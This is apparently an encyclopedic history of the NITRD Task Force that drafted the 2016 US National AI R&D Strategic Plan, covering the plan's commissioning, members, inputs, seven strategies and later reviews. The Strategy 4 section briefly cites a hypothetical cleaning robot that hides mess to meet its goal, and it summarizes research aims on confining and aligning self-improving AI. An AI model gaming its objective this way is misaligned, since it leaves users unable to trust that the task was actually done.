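# The NITRD Task Force that drafted the 2016 National AI R&D Strategic Plan

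## The government bodies involved and how the plan was commissioned

The NITRD Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary group of United States federal research officials that worked from June to September 2016. It drafted the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (the 2016 Plan), the first national plan for the AI research that federal agencies carry out or fund. NITRD, short for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development, is the federal program that coordinates agencies' computing research. A subcommittee on machine learning and AI, outside NITRD, requested the plan. The subcommittee was less than six weeks old, and its charter made it responsible for publishing such a plan.

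### From the White House down to NITRD

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), created in 1976, advises the president on science. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level body through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies. In 2016 John Holdren directed the office and chaired the council. The NSTC then had five committees, each with subcommittees and working groups of agency officials under it. Both subcommittees involved in the plan belonged to the Committee on Technology, which Thomas Kalil of OSTP chaired.

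NITRD is older than the NSTC. In the early 1990s several agencies were running high-performance computing programs and no central body coordinated them, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The Federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2016). Congress responded with the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, and in 1998 it widened the program to cover internet research. NITRD deals only with unclassified work. The Congressional Research Service counted eighteen member agencies in February 2016, among them the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. (NITRD's own newsletter counted 21 that October, plus more than 35 agencies that took part without being members.)

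NITRD has no research money to distribute. The "NITRD budget", $4.1 billion in the president's request for fiscal year 2016, is the total of the computing research in each agency's separate budget. Agencies draw up those budgets themselves, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, reviews them. NITRD could therefore use a plan to suggest where agencies should spend, but it could not direct their spending. According to the 2016 Plan's transmittal letter, agencies would continue to follow their own missions and budgets, and would coordinate so that the overall portfolio fitted the plan.

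Two bodies run the program, and their names are easy to confuse.

The NSTC's NITRD Subcommittee is in charge of the program and consists of representatives of the participating agencies, OSTP, OMB and the program's staff office. The National Archives, a member agency, summarizes the subcommittee's job as coordinating the planning, budgeting, implementation and review of computing research across the member agencies.

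The National Coordination Office (NCO), which opened in September 1992, is the staff office that supports the NITRD Subcommittee. The director of OSTP appoints the NCO's director, who reports to OSTP. *The Networking and Information Technology R&D Program* (Biegel, 2017) described the NCO as a source of technical expertise and planning, and as the program's point of contact for Congress and the White House.

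According to a history by NITRD (2012), the NCO director and the head of computing research at the NSF had co-chaired the NITRD Subcommittee, or the working group that preceded it, since fiscal year 2002. This arrangement was still in place in October 2016, when the co-chairs were Bryan Biegel of the NCO and James Kurose of the NSF.

### The ML/AI Subcommittee

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, announced that the NSTC was setting up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI (the ML/AI Subcommittee). Robohub reprinted the announcement as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). The subcommittee would first meet the following week. It would monitor progress in AI inside government, in industry and abroad, help coordinate federal activity, and spend the rest of the Obama administration getting agencies to use more AI in public services.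 Felten also announced four public workshops (OSTP ended up co-hosting five) that would feed into a public report, which became the NSTC's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016, "the policy report").

Felten's text did not mention a national research plan. This does not quite fit the 2016 Plan's transmittal letter, which says the White House had directed the creation of a research strategy as part of the 3 May actions. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a call for public comment published on 27 June, did not mention a plan either. It mentioned only a possible public report, although it did ask about gaps in AI research.

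The plan does appear in the ML/AI Subcommittee's charter, which ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017. The first co-chairs were Felten and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology who also sat on the Task Force. Garris, in *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide deck from after Felten's time as co-chair, listed the charter's seven functions. (By then Daniel Oates of the State Department had the other chair.) Most of the seven concern advice to the White House, the use of AI in government and science policy more broadly. Two concern NITRD:

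- to support and advise NITRD's work in coordinating federally funded research;
- to publish a strategic plan for unclassified AI research and development, "in consultation with NITRD".

NITRD's Task Force drafted the plan, and the NITRD Subcommittee's name is on the cover, although on a plain reading of the assignment, the ML/AI Subcommittee was supposed to produce the plan and NITRD was supposed to comment on it.

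The ML/AI Subcommittee was not NITRD's superior, either. The White House, on its archived page *NSTC Committee on Technology*, listed eleven sub-groups of that committee, and the ML/AI and NITRD Subcommittees are both on the list, along with groups on nanotechnology and advanced manufacturing. They were siblings, and neither was part of the other. (NITRD has since moved. On its current *Organization* page, NITRD places its subcommittee under a different NSTC committee, the Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise.)

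### Why the drafting went to NITRD

No official document gives a reason for the hand-over. What follows is inference, though the facts behind it are on record.

NITRD was most likely given the task because it already did this kind of work. In the policy report, the National Science and Technology Council described NITRD as the program through which the government manages its support for unclassified AI research, which was the research that the plan was chartered to cover. According to its first newsletter (NITRD, 2016), the program had also recently led or helped to produce three federal research strategies, on cybersecurity in February, big data in May and privacy on 1 July. OSTP had asked a NITRD group to lead the privacy strategy, so there was a precedent for commissioning a plan this way.

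Workload probably mattered too. According to Garris's dates, the ML/AI Subcommittee was writing the policy report from May to September. Three of the five workshops were still to come when it made its request on 15 June. A second long document due the same autumn would have been a lot of work for a group that had only just started meeting.

The ML/AI Subcommittee's membership may have been a further reason, though this is more speculative. Twenty departments and agencies and seven White House offices had seats on it. Several of these, such as the Social Security Administration and the Department of Labor, were there mainly as possible users of AI. Labor's entire research budget was $14 million, compared with more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health. This membership made sense for discussing AI in public services, but the agencies that fund research were a more obvious choice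 for ranking research priorities.

### Who received the request

The ML/AI Subcommittee attached three conditions to its request: the plan should set clear research priorities that served strategic goals, steer federal money toward areas where industry was unlikely to invest, and address the need for more trained AI researchers.

On who received this request, the 2016 Plan contains three different accounts:

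- **Executive summary:** on 15 June 2016 the ML/AI Subcommittee directed the NITRD Subcommittee to create the plan, and the Task Force came into being afterwards.
- **Introduction:** in June 2016 the ML/AI Subcommittee tasked the NCO.
- **Transmittal letter of 13 October:** the NITRD Subcommittee tasked the Task Force, at the request of the ML/AI Subcommittee.

A fourth account, the earliest, is in NITRD's July newsletter, where NITRD wrote that OSTP had given it the job. By October, NITRD had switched to the version in the executive summary.

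These accounts are mostly consistent. The executive summary and the letter describe two steps of one process, in which the ML/AI Subcommittee made a request to the NITRD Subcommittee, which then gave the Task Force the assignment. The July version is imprecise rather than wrong, since Felten, who co-chaired the ML/AI Subcommittee, worked at OSTP. Only the introduction doesn't fit. But the NCO's director co-chaired the NITRD Subcommittee and the NCO's staff supported it, so a request to either would have reached mostly the same people, and the writer may not have thought the difference mattered.

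The executive summary's version is the best supported, because it alone has an exact date and its recipient matches the one in the letter and the October newsletter. The letter is weaker as independent evidence than its signatures suggest, because Biegel, one of the two signatories, became NCO director only in August 2016, two months after the request. (Keith Marzullo was still signing the director's column in the July newsletter.) The letter's phrase "at the request of" may be better on tone than the executive summary's "directed", which is a strong word between two subcommittees of equal rank. But NITRD would have found it hard to turn down a request from a group with an OSTP co-chair, because OSTP appoints the NCO's director.

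### Why a temporary group

NITRD had no obvious group to assign the plan to. A standing group on big data had produced its big data plan, but the National Science and Technology Council acknowledged in a footnote to the 2016 Plan that NITRD had no working group devoted to coordinating AI research across agencies. Several groups covered parts of the subject, including one on robotics and intelligent systems and another on the analysis of video and images. The gap was large, given that the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015.

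Setting up a task force was a normal way for NITRD to fill such a gap. In the same October newsletter, NITRD described a task force that was to write a federal strategy for smart cities and said it planned another on broadband research. It was also not unusual for a strategy to come before a permanent group. NITRD announced a standing working group on privacy research only after the privacy strategy was out. The wait was longer for AI, whose NITRD working group dates from 2018.

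### Two reports

The ML/AI Subcommittee handled the policy questions itself. Its policy report makes 23 recommendations on matters such as regulating self-driving cars and drones, releasing government data, and hiring technical experts at agencies that regulate AI products. The report also takes positions of a kind that the 2016 Plan avoids, such as the Committee on Technology's judgment that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The Committee reasoned that the right near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not the worries were justified.

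The Task Force covered a narrower subject, the research the government should fund. In the 2016 Plan, the National Science and Technology Council said it was not trying to set policy on the research or use of AI. It also left out AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The policy report covers jobs only briefly. OSTP addressed these effects in a third report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December 2016.

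In July, NITRD expected the research plan to come out as an appendix to the White House's broader policy report. When both documents came out in October, the plan was a "companion document" with its own cover and letter. The letter at the front of the policy report still came from more senior officials, Holdren and US chief technology officer Megan Smith, and the Committee on Technology reviewed that report and concurred with it. Biegel and Kurose, the co-chairs of a subcommittee two levels below Holdren's council, signed the letter in the 2016 Plan.

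The two documents' subjects overlap. The policy report also calls on the government to prioritize basic and long-term AI research because private firms are unlikely to fund enough of it, and the 2016 Plan is based on the same argument. Both documents discuss safety and fairness, but the policy report treats them mostly as problems for regulators and practitioners, while the 2016 Plan treats them as problems for researchers. The documents overlap most clearly on the workforce. The 2016 Plan ends by recommending a study of how the country could sustain a healthy supply of AI researchers. The policy report recommends a similar study that also covers specialists and users of AI, and assigns it jointly to the ML/AI Subcommittee, the NITRD Subcommittee and the NSTC's committee on science education.

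## Who sat on the Task Force and how it drafted the plan

Thirteen people sat on the Task Force, each from a different federal body. The co-chairs were Lynne Parker, who headed the National Science Foundation's division for information and intelligent systems, and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). The 2016 Plan lists all the members at the front.

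| Name | Body | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| Lynne Parker (co-chair) | National Science Foundation (NSF) | Funds research, mostly at universities |
| Jason Matheny (co-chair) | IARPA | Funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies |
| Milton Corn | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Funds and carries out medical research |
| William Ford | National Institute of Justice (NIJ) | Research arm of the Justice Department |
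| Michael Garris | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Develops measurement methods and technical standards |
| Steven Knox | National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers intelligence from foreign communications |
| John Launchbury | DARPA | Funds high-risk military research |
| Richard Linderman | Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) | The defense secretary's own staff |
| Nikunj Oza | NASA | Space and aeronautics |
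| Robinson Pino | Department of Energy | Runs national laboratories and supercomputers |
| Gregory Shannon | OSTP | White House science office |
| Scott Tousley | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Border security, cybersecurity and disaster response |
| Faisal D'Souza (technical coordinator) | NCO | NITRD's staff office |

Five of the thirteen members came from civilian science agencies (NSF, NIH, NIST, NASA and Energy). Six came from security agencies in defense (DARPA and OSD), intelligence (IARPA and the NSA), and law enforcement and homeland security (NIJ and DHS). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it could also count as defense. The security agencies also fund a good deal of open research, which makes their large share of the seats less surprising for a plan that covered only unclassified research.

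The Task Force had no representatives from companies, universities, or the departments that were mainly potential users of AI, such as Labor and Education.

### Garris's two positions

Garris co-chaired the ML/AI Subcommittee and sat on the Task Force, and so could tell the drafters what the subcommittee wanted and update the subcommittee on the draft's progress. No published document describes Garris doing either, but the subcommittee had little apparent need for a more formal channel.

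The Task Force and the ML/AI Subcommittee drew on many of the same agencies. The National Science and Technology Council's policy report lists the departments and offices represented on the Subcommittee. Every body with a seat on the Task Force except the NCO is on that list, either directly or through its parent department. The list names no individuals except the co-chairs and an executive secretary, so people other than Garris may also have belonged to both groups.

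This made it easy to hold the consultation the charter called for, but it also left the ML/AI Subcommittee poorly placed to review the finished plan independently.

### Thirteen seats and sixteen agencies

In its October 2016 newsletter, NITRD described the Task Force as including experts from "16 Departments and Federal agencies", which is three more than the roster supports. The newsletter doesn't name the sixteen. Garris does list sixteen bodies, on the same slide as the roster, under the words "With agency input/approval from". Eleven of them had a seat. The other five are:

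- **Department of Defense:** the parent of OSD, DARPA and the NSA, all of which are on the list separately.
- **Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI):** the parent of IARPA, also on the list separately.
- **Department of Transportation (DOT):** no seat, although one of its staff, David Kuehn, is among the plan's additional contributors.
- **Environmental Protection Agency (EPA):** no seat and no named contributor.
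- **FBI:** no seat and no named contributor, although NIJ, another part of the Justice Department, had a seat.

OSTP and the NCO had seats on the Task Force but are missing from Garris's list of sixteen. Garris gave no reason, but the most likely one is that both are coordinating offices and the slide was about the agencies whose research the plan would affect.

The newsletter's figure of sixteen probably comes from this list or an earlier version of it. The thirteen bodies on the roster plus the Defense Department, DOT and the Naval Research Laboratory, which all had staff among the additional contributors, also make sixteen. But that means counting the NCO as an agency, which seems questionable.

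Either way, sixteen is a generous count. Merging each body on Garris's list into its parent leaves eleven separate departments and independent agencies. The Task Force itself had thirteen members from thirteen bodies, and sixteen better describes the wider group of agencies that had some influence on the text.

### Who wrote the text

The National Science and Technology Council also thanked seventeen people outside the Task Force who "helped write, edit, and review the document":

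- **NSF:** Chaitan Baru, Tatiana Korelsky, Terence Langendoen, Hector Munoz-Avila and Sylvia Spengler
- **Defense Department:** Ronald Ferguson and Dai Kim, plus Donald Sofge of the Naval Research Laboratory
- **DHS:** Eric Harder and Erin Kenneally
- **NIST:** KC Morris and Craig Schlenoff
- **NITRD:** Nancy Forbes and Peter Lyster
- **NIH:** Thomas Rindflesch
- **DOT:** David Kuehn
- **Presidential Innovation Fellows**, a program that brings outside technologists into government for a short time: Eric Daimler

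Together with the Task Force, that makes thirty named people. Six, counting Parker, were from NSF, as many as from the whole Defense Department, including the NSA. NSF staff may well have done much of the writing, since one of the co-chairs ran an NSF division, but these counts can't confirm it. The acknowledgment covers writing, editing and reviewing in a single phrase, without separating people who drafted pages from people who corrected them, and the plan's sections have no bylines.

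Biographies of Parker differ slightly on Parker's role. The one published with Parker's later talk, *An Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*, describes Parker as one of the Task Force's two co-chairs. A more recent one from ETEC (2025), a regional business group in Tennessee, says Parker "led the development" of the plan. Both could be true, since co-chairs don't always do equal work. But the roster lists Parker and Matheny at the same rank, and a speaker's biography is weak evidence of how two people divided a job nine years earlier.

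Better evidence would have to come from the Task Force's own papers, but no charter or meeting minutes appear to be public. It is not known how often the group met, who drafted which section or what the members disagreed about.

### What the Task Force had to work with

Garris dated the drafting to June through September 2016. The request came on 15 June, so the Task Force had at most about fifteen weeks. In the plan's introduction, the National Science and Technology Council listed five sources of input: federal agencies, an OMB data call, public discussions at AI meetings, OSTP's request for information, and published work on AI.

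The agencies could describe which AI projects they were already running and which of their problems existing AI could not solve, information that no outsider had in full. Some were also working on plans for parts of the field, including robotics, health information technology, and video and image analysis.

The data call, a request from OMB for figures, went to every agency that invested in computing research. The Task Force needed to know where money was already going before it could guide future spending. The plan's estimate of federal AI spending in 2015 probably also came from the data call, although the plan gives no source for it. Federal budgets don't show where industry intends to invest, so for that the Task Force had to rely on publications, what people said at meetings and the public comments.

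### The workshops

The meetings included the public workshops that OSTP co-hosted between May and July. The policy report has the details:

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | OSTP's co-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
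| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online.

Official documents differ on whether there were four workshops or five. OSTP had announced four, and the 2016 Plan still gives that number. The extra one is the Palo Alto session, held at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit. Five days after that session, on 28 June, the Computing Community Consortium (2016), an organization of computing researchers, still called that day's workshop in Pittsburgh the third and the New York workshop the "fourth and final". OSTP seems to have added Palo Alto to the series only afterwards.

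None of the workshops was set up to produce a research plan. Thomas Kalil of OSTP asked for the Washington workshop in March, at a meeting of the Computing Community Consortium's council, according to the consortium's notes. This was three months before anyone asked NITRD for a plan. The speakers in Washington talked mostly about applications, such as traffic lights that adapt to traffic, the tracking of endangered animals and better patrol routes against poachers. Such talks could give the Task Force examples of what AI was good for and some idea of where it fell short. The Pittsburgh workshop, on the safety and control of AI systems, was closer to a research agenda because these were largely unsolved technical problems.

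The Task Force did use some of this material. The plan cites the presentations from the Washington workshop to support its claims about AI's social benefits. For its assumptions about AI's future, it cites remarks that Jason Furman, then chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, made at New York University on 7 July, the day of the workshop there.

### The request for information

The RFI was open from 27 June to 22 July, so the public had less than four weeks to respond. OSTP set a limit of 2,000 words per response and listed eleven topics. The first four repeated the subjects of the four workshops first planned. Several of the others were much more useful for a research plan:

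- the most pressing fundamental questions in AI research;
- the most important gaps in that research;
- the training that scientists would need, and the difficulty universities had in keeping faculty while enrollment in AI courses grew;
- steps that would encourage research across disciplines;
- specific datasets that could speed up the development of AI.

These correspond closely to the ML/AI Subcommittee's conditions for the plan, though this may be a coincidence. The notice came out twelve days after the request to NITRD, but OSTP could have drafted the questions earlier, and its stated aim of "recommending directions for research" would have been reason enough to ask them.

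OSTP received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organizations and companies, and published them on 6 September (Felten and Lyons, 2016), when the drafting was in its last month. The Task Force could have seen them sooner, because one of its members, Gregory Shannon, worked at OSTP, but there is no record of when it read them or what it changed as a result. Public comment on a draft might have mattered more, but the plan does not list it among its inputs, so people outside government seem to have answered general questions about AI without seeing the text.

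### Approval and release

Only Garris's slide mentions agency approval, and its wording, "input/approval", doesn't show which of the sixteen bodies approved the text and which only contributed to it. Approval probably committed an agency to little, because an agency could agree to the plan without promising to spend anything.

The White House released the plan and the policy report together on 12 October 2016. That is the date in NITRD's newsletter, and Kirkpatrick (2016), in *The White House sizes up the future of artificial intelligence*, also reported that day that both documents were out. The plan's transmittal letter, however, bears the date 13 October, a day after the release. (The letter in the policy report is dated the 12th.)

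The likely explanation is the White House Frontiers Conference, a meeting in Pittsburgh on the future of science and technology. The plan's letter may have been dated for the conference, and the White House then released the documents a day early. The White House announcement, reposted by beSpacific, said President Obama would host the conference "this Thursday", which was 13 October. In a post of 18 October, the Computing Community Consortium wrote that the conference and the release of the two reports had been coordinated, and that the plan had received less press than the policy report.

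## What the Task Force put in the plan and what it left out

As requested, the Task Force prioritized federal funding for research that industry was unlikely to support. It justified this choice with a standard argument from economics. Once someone publishes a basic research result, anyone can use it, including competitors of the company that paid for the work. Because the company gets only part of the benefit, it will usually spend less on such research than the results are worth to society. Economists call something that everyone can use like this a public good. The 2016 Plan mentions only the "typical underinvestment problem surrounding public goods" and does not estimate how large the problem was in AI.

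The Task Force also argued that few companies would wait decades for research to produce results. The World Wide Web and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks, which was behind much of the recent progress in AI) had their foundations in the 1960s, and both took more than thirty years of research to become useful. The Task Force also wanted public money for AI in areas such as public health, criminal justice and environmental sustainability, because some of that work would never have much of a consumer market.

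The Task Force based the rule on several assumptions about the future. It expected AI to become more capable and more common, its effects on society to grow, industry to keep raising its investment, and demand for AI experts to rise in companies, universities and government. It also assumed that industry would still neglect some important research, and the whole plan depends on this assumption. But the plan contains no survey of what companies were funding. Its figures on industry, such as a fourfold rise in venture capital for AI startups from 2013 to 2014, show that spending was rising but not which research was neglected.

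In practice the rule excluded very little. The priorities include better processors, robots and language processing, all of which companies were already selling in 2016. The Task Force had a reasonable case for including language processing, because existing products could recognize fluent English in a quiet room but could not cope with noisy surroundings, children's speech or sign languages. The case for processors is weaker, since chip companies have an obvious interest in making faster ones. The Task Force also included general-purpose AI, meaning systems with the breadth of human intelligence, because most researchers thought it was decades away. Companies now pay for most of the work on such systems, so the rule no longer supports including them.

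### The seven strategies

The plan groups its priorities into seven strategies, arranged in layers. Strategies 3 to 7 are foundations that every AI system needs, and Strategies 1 and 2 are basic research that builds on them.

| Strategy | Layer | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term investment in AI research | Basic research | General-purpose AI, perception, robots, the theoretical limits of AI |
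| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Basic research | Interfaces, language processing, devices that support human memory and awareness |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | Foundation | Fairness, transparency, systems that can reason about ethics |
| 4. Safety and security | Foundation | Explanation of results, testing, protection against attacks |
| 5. Shared datasets and test environments | Foundation | Open government data, safe ways to share sensitive data, open-source software |
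| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Foundation | Common tests and measures of performance |
| 7. Workforce needs | Foundation | Data on the supply of AI researchers and the demand for them |

The layer above these two contains fourteen applications, including medicine, farming, law and marketing. Marketing is a slightly odd choice, given the selection rule. The plan gives the applications no strategy of their own, because the Task Force expected them to benefit from the research in the lower layers.

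The Task Force put ethics and safety among the plan's foundations, next to datasets and benchmarks. The plan therefore treats them as part of the groundwork for all AI research, as necessary to a project on medical imaging or farm robots as to one on ethics.

The arrangement is less useful for deciding what to fund first, and would give little help to an agency with money for only one new program. The ML/AI Subcommittee had asked for a clear set of priorities, but the National Science and Technology Council stated that the order of the strategies was not a ranking. It did call long-term research "one of the most important" priorities, and Strategy 1, which covers it, is the longest, with nine research areas. The Task Force covered so much because AI is broad and its subfields have many needs in common.

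### Siri as evidence

Four boxed examples in the plan describe work by individual agencies. The best known is about a DARPA program called Personalized Assistant that Learns. DARPA wanted software assistants that could learn from experience and take spoken instructions, and the Army used some of the results in a command-and-control system. DARPA also encouraged the researchers to find commercial uses, which led to the founding of Siri Inc. in 2007. Apple bought the company in April 2010, and its product became the iPhone's voice assistant.

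This is a good example of public research turning into a product that millions of people use. It is weaker evidence for the selection rule, because the plan gives no reason to think that companies would not have built a voice assistant anyway. The plan also doesn't give the program's cost or mention any programs that failed. The other three examples come from NIH, NSF and NASA. All four agencies had a seat on the Task Force, and they naturally picked successes.

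The NIH example comes from a 2016 contest to detect the spread of breast cancer in tissue images. The best AI system had an error rate of 7.5% and a pathologist had one of 3.5%, but combining their judgments reduced the rate to 0.5%. The Task Force placed this under Strategy 1 as a success for basic research, but it is an even better argument for Strategy 2, on collaboration between people and AI.

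### Strategy 4: safety and security

The National Science and Technology Council described the lack of methods for making AI systems safe and predictable as "a critical gap in current AI technology". Strategy 4 gives four reasons why the problem is hard, for which the Task Force cited a 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems:

- Complex and uncertain environments: a system may meet conditions that its designers never considered, and there are too many possible conditions to test them all.
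- Emergent behavior: a system that keeps learning after its release may come to behave in ways that are difficult to predict.
- Goal misspecification: human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the goal in the program may differ from the one the programmer had in mind. A cleaning robot with the goal of leaving no visible mess, for example, could hide the mess.
- Human-machine interactions: people respond to the same system in different ways, and their responses can affect its safety.

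The Task Force then called for research in five areas, one of which was explanation. Deep-learning systems are opaque to their users, which is a problem for a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. Some older methods, such as decision trees, have explanations built in but are generally less accurate, so the Task Force wanted systems that could explain their own results.

The National AI R&D Strategic Plan lists properties of complex machines that people already trust, such as the manual controls of a car. Users can see how these machines work, check them, believe their outputs, depend on them to do what was intended and take back control when necessary. The plan also warns that software quality is inconsistent and that operators need proper training.

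The third area is verification, which checks whether a system meets its formal specification, and validation, which checks whether it meets the user's actual needs. The difference matters for goal misspecification, because a system could satisfy a badly written specification and still do the wrong thing. The Task Force also wanted ways for systems that run unsupervised for long periods to detect, diagnose and repair their own faults.

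This part of the plan includes the NASA example, in which software learns what normal sensor readings look like and flags unusual ones. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing the software on a C-130 transport plane and almost immediately recovered ten times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. The example doesn't quite fit here because it is about using AI to make aircraft safer, and it gives little guidance on how to check whether an AI system is safe.

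Security against attacks covers ordinary hacking as well as attacks that only work on AI. An attacker could contaminate the data a system learns from, or alter an object slightly so the system fails to recognize it. The plan mentions prosthetics that fool facial recognition.

### The passage on long-term safety

The last area, "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", gets two sentences, fewer than a hundred words in a plan of about forty pages. In the first, the Task Force raised the possibility that AI systems may eventually make substantial changes to their own software, which it called "recursive self-improvement". In the second, it asked for research on four ways to keep such systems safe:

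- designs that check whether a system still behaves as its human designers originally intended;
- ways to confine a system while people are evaluating it;
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users value or intend;
- sets of values that a system provably cannot change when it modifies itself.

The passage has no examples and no citations of its own. The Task Force did cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers, in a footnote where the plan introduces safety research as a whole. That paper came out in June 2016, the month the Task Force started work. The same footnote lists a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI. So the drafters knew the current literature but summarized very little of it.

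The plan's section making the case for pursuing general-purpose AI is more than twice as long as this passage on controlling systems that could rewrite themselves. Both are short, though, and length is a crude measure of importance. The Task Force gave no reason for the difference. It most likely thought both kinds of system were far off, while most of Strategy 4 dealt with problems that agencies already had.

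The Task Force included the passage even though the policy report held that superintelligence should barely affect current policy. Funding some early research is compatible with that view, and the passage put such research on an official list of federal priorities, which an agency could cite if it wanted to fund the work.

### Limits, money and recommendations

Because agencies control their own budgets, the National Science and Technology Council set objectives for the government as a whole but not research agendas for individual agencies. The drawback is that no agency is responsible for any of the seven strategies. The Task Force left the details to later "roadmaps" and didn't say who should write them.

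The plan also leaves out AI policy and AI's effects on jobs, although it names labor market disruption as a risk. On both subjects it refers readers to Jason Furman's remarks in New York. The White House went much further that December in its report on AI and the economy, which called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans who lose out because of automation.

The plan commits no money and sets no deadlines. NITRD could not promise other agencies' money, but it could have set deadlines for its own tasks. The plan's only figure for total federal spending on AI research is the estimate for 2015, which it doesn't break down by strategy. The missing breakdown is a weakness because one of the plan's stated purposes was to help track federal investment, and without it nobody could tell later whether spending on safety, for example, had gone up.

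Those tasks are in the two recommendations at the end:

- **An implementation framework.** Agencies should work through NITRD to coordinate research on Strategies 1 to 6. New funding programs "may need to be established", and NITRD "should consider" forming a working group on AI.
- **A workforce study.** NITRD should find out how many AI researchers the country has and needs, after which the appropriate agencies should act on the results.

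Both recommendations are for more planning. That was defensible for the workforce recommendation, because there were no official figures on AI researchers and the Task Force had only press and academic reports of a shortage. The wording on the working group could have been stronger, since NITRD had no such group.

### How researchers judged the plan

The earliest response from researchers was friendly but not very informative. *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference and the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (Wright, Hager and Mynatt, 2016), written for the Computing Community Consortium six days after the release, reproduced the seven strategies and two recommendations without criticizing any of them, and praised the conference rather than the plan. The consortium was not a neutral judge. It had co-hosted the Washington workshop, and its members stood to gain from more federal research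 money. It had also answered OSTP's request for information, as *White House OSTP Report* (Wright and Hager, 2016) had mentioned the week before.

More detailed comments came in the fall of 2018, when NITRD asked the public how to update the plan. NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018) lists 46 responses from companies, universities, professional societies and individuals. At least two of the letters were addressed to Faisal D'Souza, who had been the Task Force's technical coordinator. Because the request invited suggestions, a respondent who listed many missing topics didn't necessarily dislike the plan. The general verdicts were positive. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, was mainly concerned with national strategy in *Request for Information Response* (2018), but he called the plan "a commendable step forward". MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government,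 judged it technically accurate.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the largest society of AI researchers, reviewed the plan strategy by strategy. AAAI (2018) called it "a significant document" but wanted much more money behind it. It argued that existing funding programs and industry projects were unlikely to solve the hardest problems, such as giving machines common sense, because these require long collaboration between fields. NSF had run effective programs of this type, but they lasted only a few years, too short for a professor to risk a career on. The Task Force would presumably answer that agencies control their own budgets. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, accepted that the plan was not a budget proposal but argued that it should still have pressed Congress on underinvestment. The Center pointed out that in 2017 NSF received $174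 million worth of AI proposals that it rated competitive or better but could not afford to fund.

On safety, AAAI asked for a discipline of AI safety engineering that would draw on other branches of engineering. It also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. The plan proposes no such limits, because limits on use are policy, which the Task Force had excluded. AAAI did not ask for more on long-term safety. It wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, and it worried that exaggerated fears would hold back research. To show how narrow AI was, it cited IBM's Watson and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could each do only one thing. That was a fair point in 2018, but it is much weaker now that single systems can do many kinds of work.

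AAAI also wanted the government to fund research on how AI affects work, productivity and the distribution of wealth. This criticism has merit because the plan was supposed to set research priorities. The Task Force left out jobs because another document discussed them, but that document did not set priorities for research.

Critics also didn't want to wait for the workforce study. The Task Force wanted data before acting, but the Center for Data Innovation thought some of the problems were already clear. It cited figures showing that 58% of new computer science PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2015, up from 38% in 2005, and proposed awards for young researchers who stayed at universities. Both positions are reasonable, since a national study would have helped set the size of such a program but wasn't needed to start a small one.

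Some of the Center for Data Innovation's other objections were less fair. It asked for research on how AI systems could work with one another, which the plan already covers under Strategy 1. Its objection about cybersecurity was stronger. The Task Force had kept its own discussion short and referred readers to NITRD's separate cybersecurity plan, which, according to the Center, barely mentioned machine learning.

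MITRE objected to the plan's scope. It put venture capital investment in AI at $6 billion in 2017, about four times what the government spent, and argued that a truly national plan had to include private activity. The Task Force covered only federally funded research because that was its assignment. But MITRE's objection applies even to a plan limited to federal research, because the plan was based on what industry will not fund, and identifying that requires a good account of what industry already funds.

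The Computing Community Consortium's own 2018 comments were mild. *CCC Response to NITRD* (2018), a summary by its parent body, CRA, gives the main point as being that learning from data is only one part of an intelligent system. The Task Force had made nearly the same point in its introduction. The consortium also announced its own research roadmap, with Yolanda Gil as one of the two leaders. Gil also submitted AAAI's response, and AAAI, ACM, CRA and SIAM endorsed the consortium's comments in a joint letter, *RFI Response* (2018). Because these groups overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general thought than the number of signatures would suggest.

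## How NITRD has coordinated federal AI research since 2016

The 2016 Plan's first recommendation, that NITRD consider forming a working group on AI, took about twenty months to carry out. On 27 June 2018, OSTP and a new senior body, the NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, approved the NITRD AI R&D Interagency Working Group (the AI working group). NITRD announced that the decision implemented the plan's recommendation. The change of administration in January 2017 probably explains part of the delay. The ML/AI Subcommittee's charter expired that July, and a year later NITRD described it as "recently reconstituted".

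### The AI working group and the bodies above it

The first co-chairs were Henry Kautz of NSF and Jeff Alstott of IARPA, so the agencies that had led the Task Force also led its permanent successor. Kautz held Lynne Parker's former position at NSF. Alstott was a program manager, a more junior position than Jason Matheny had held.

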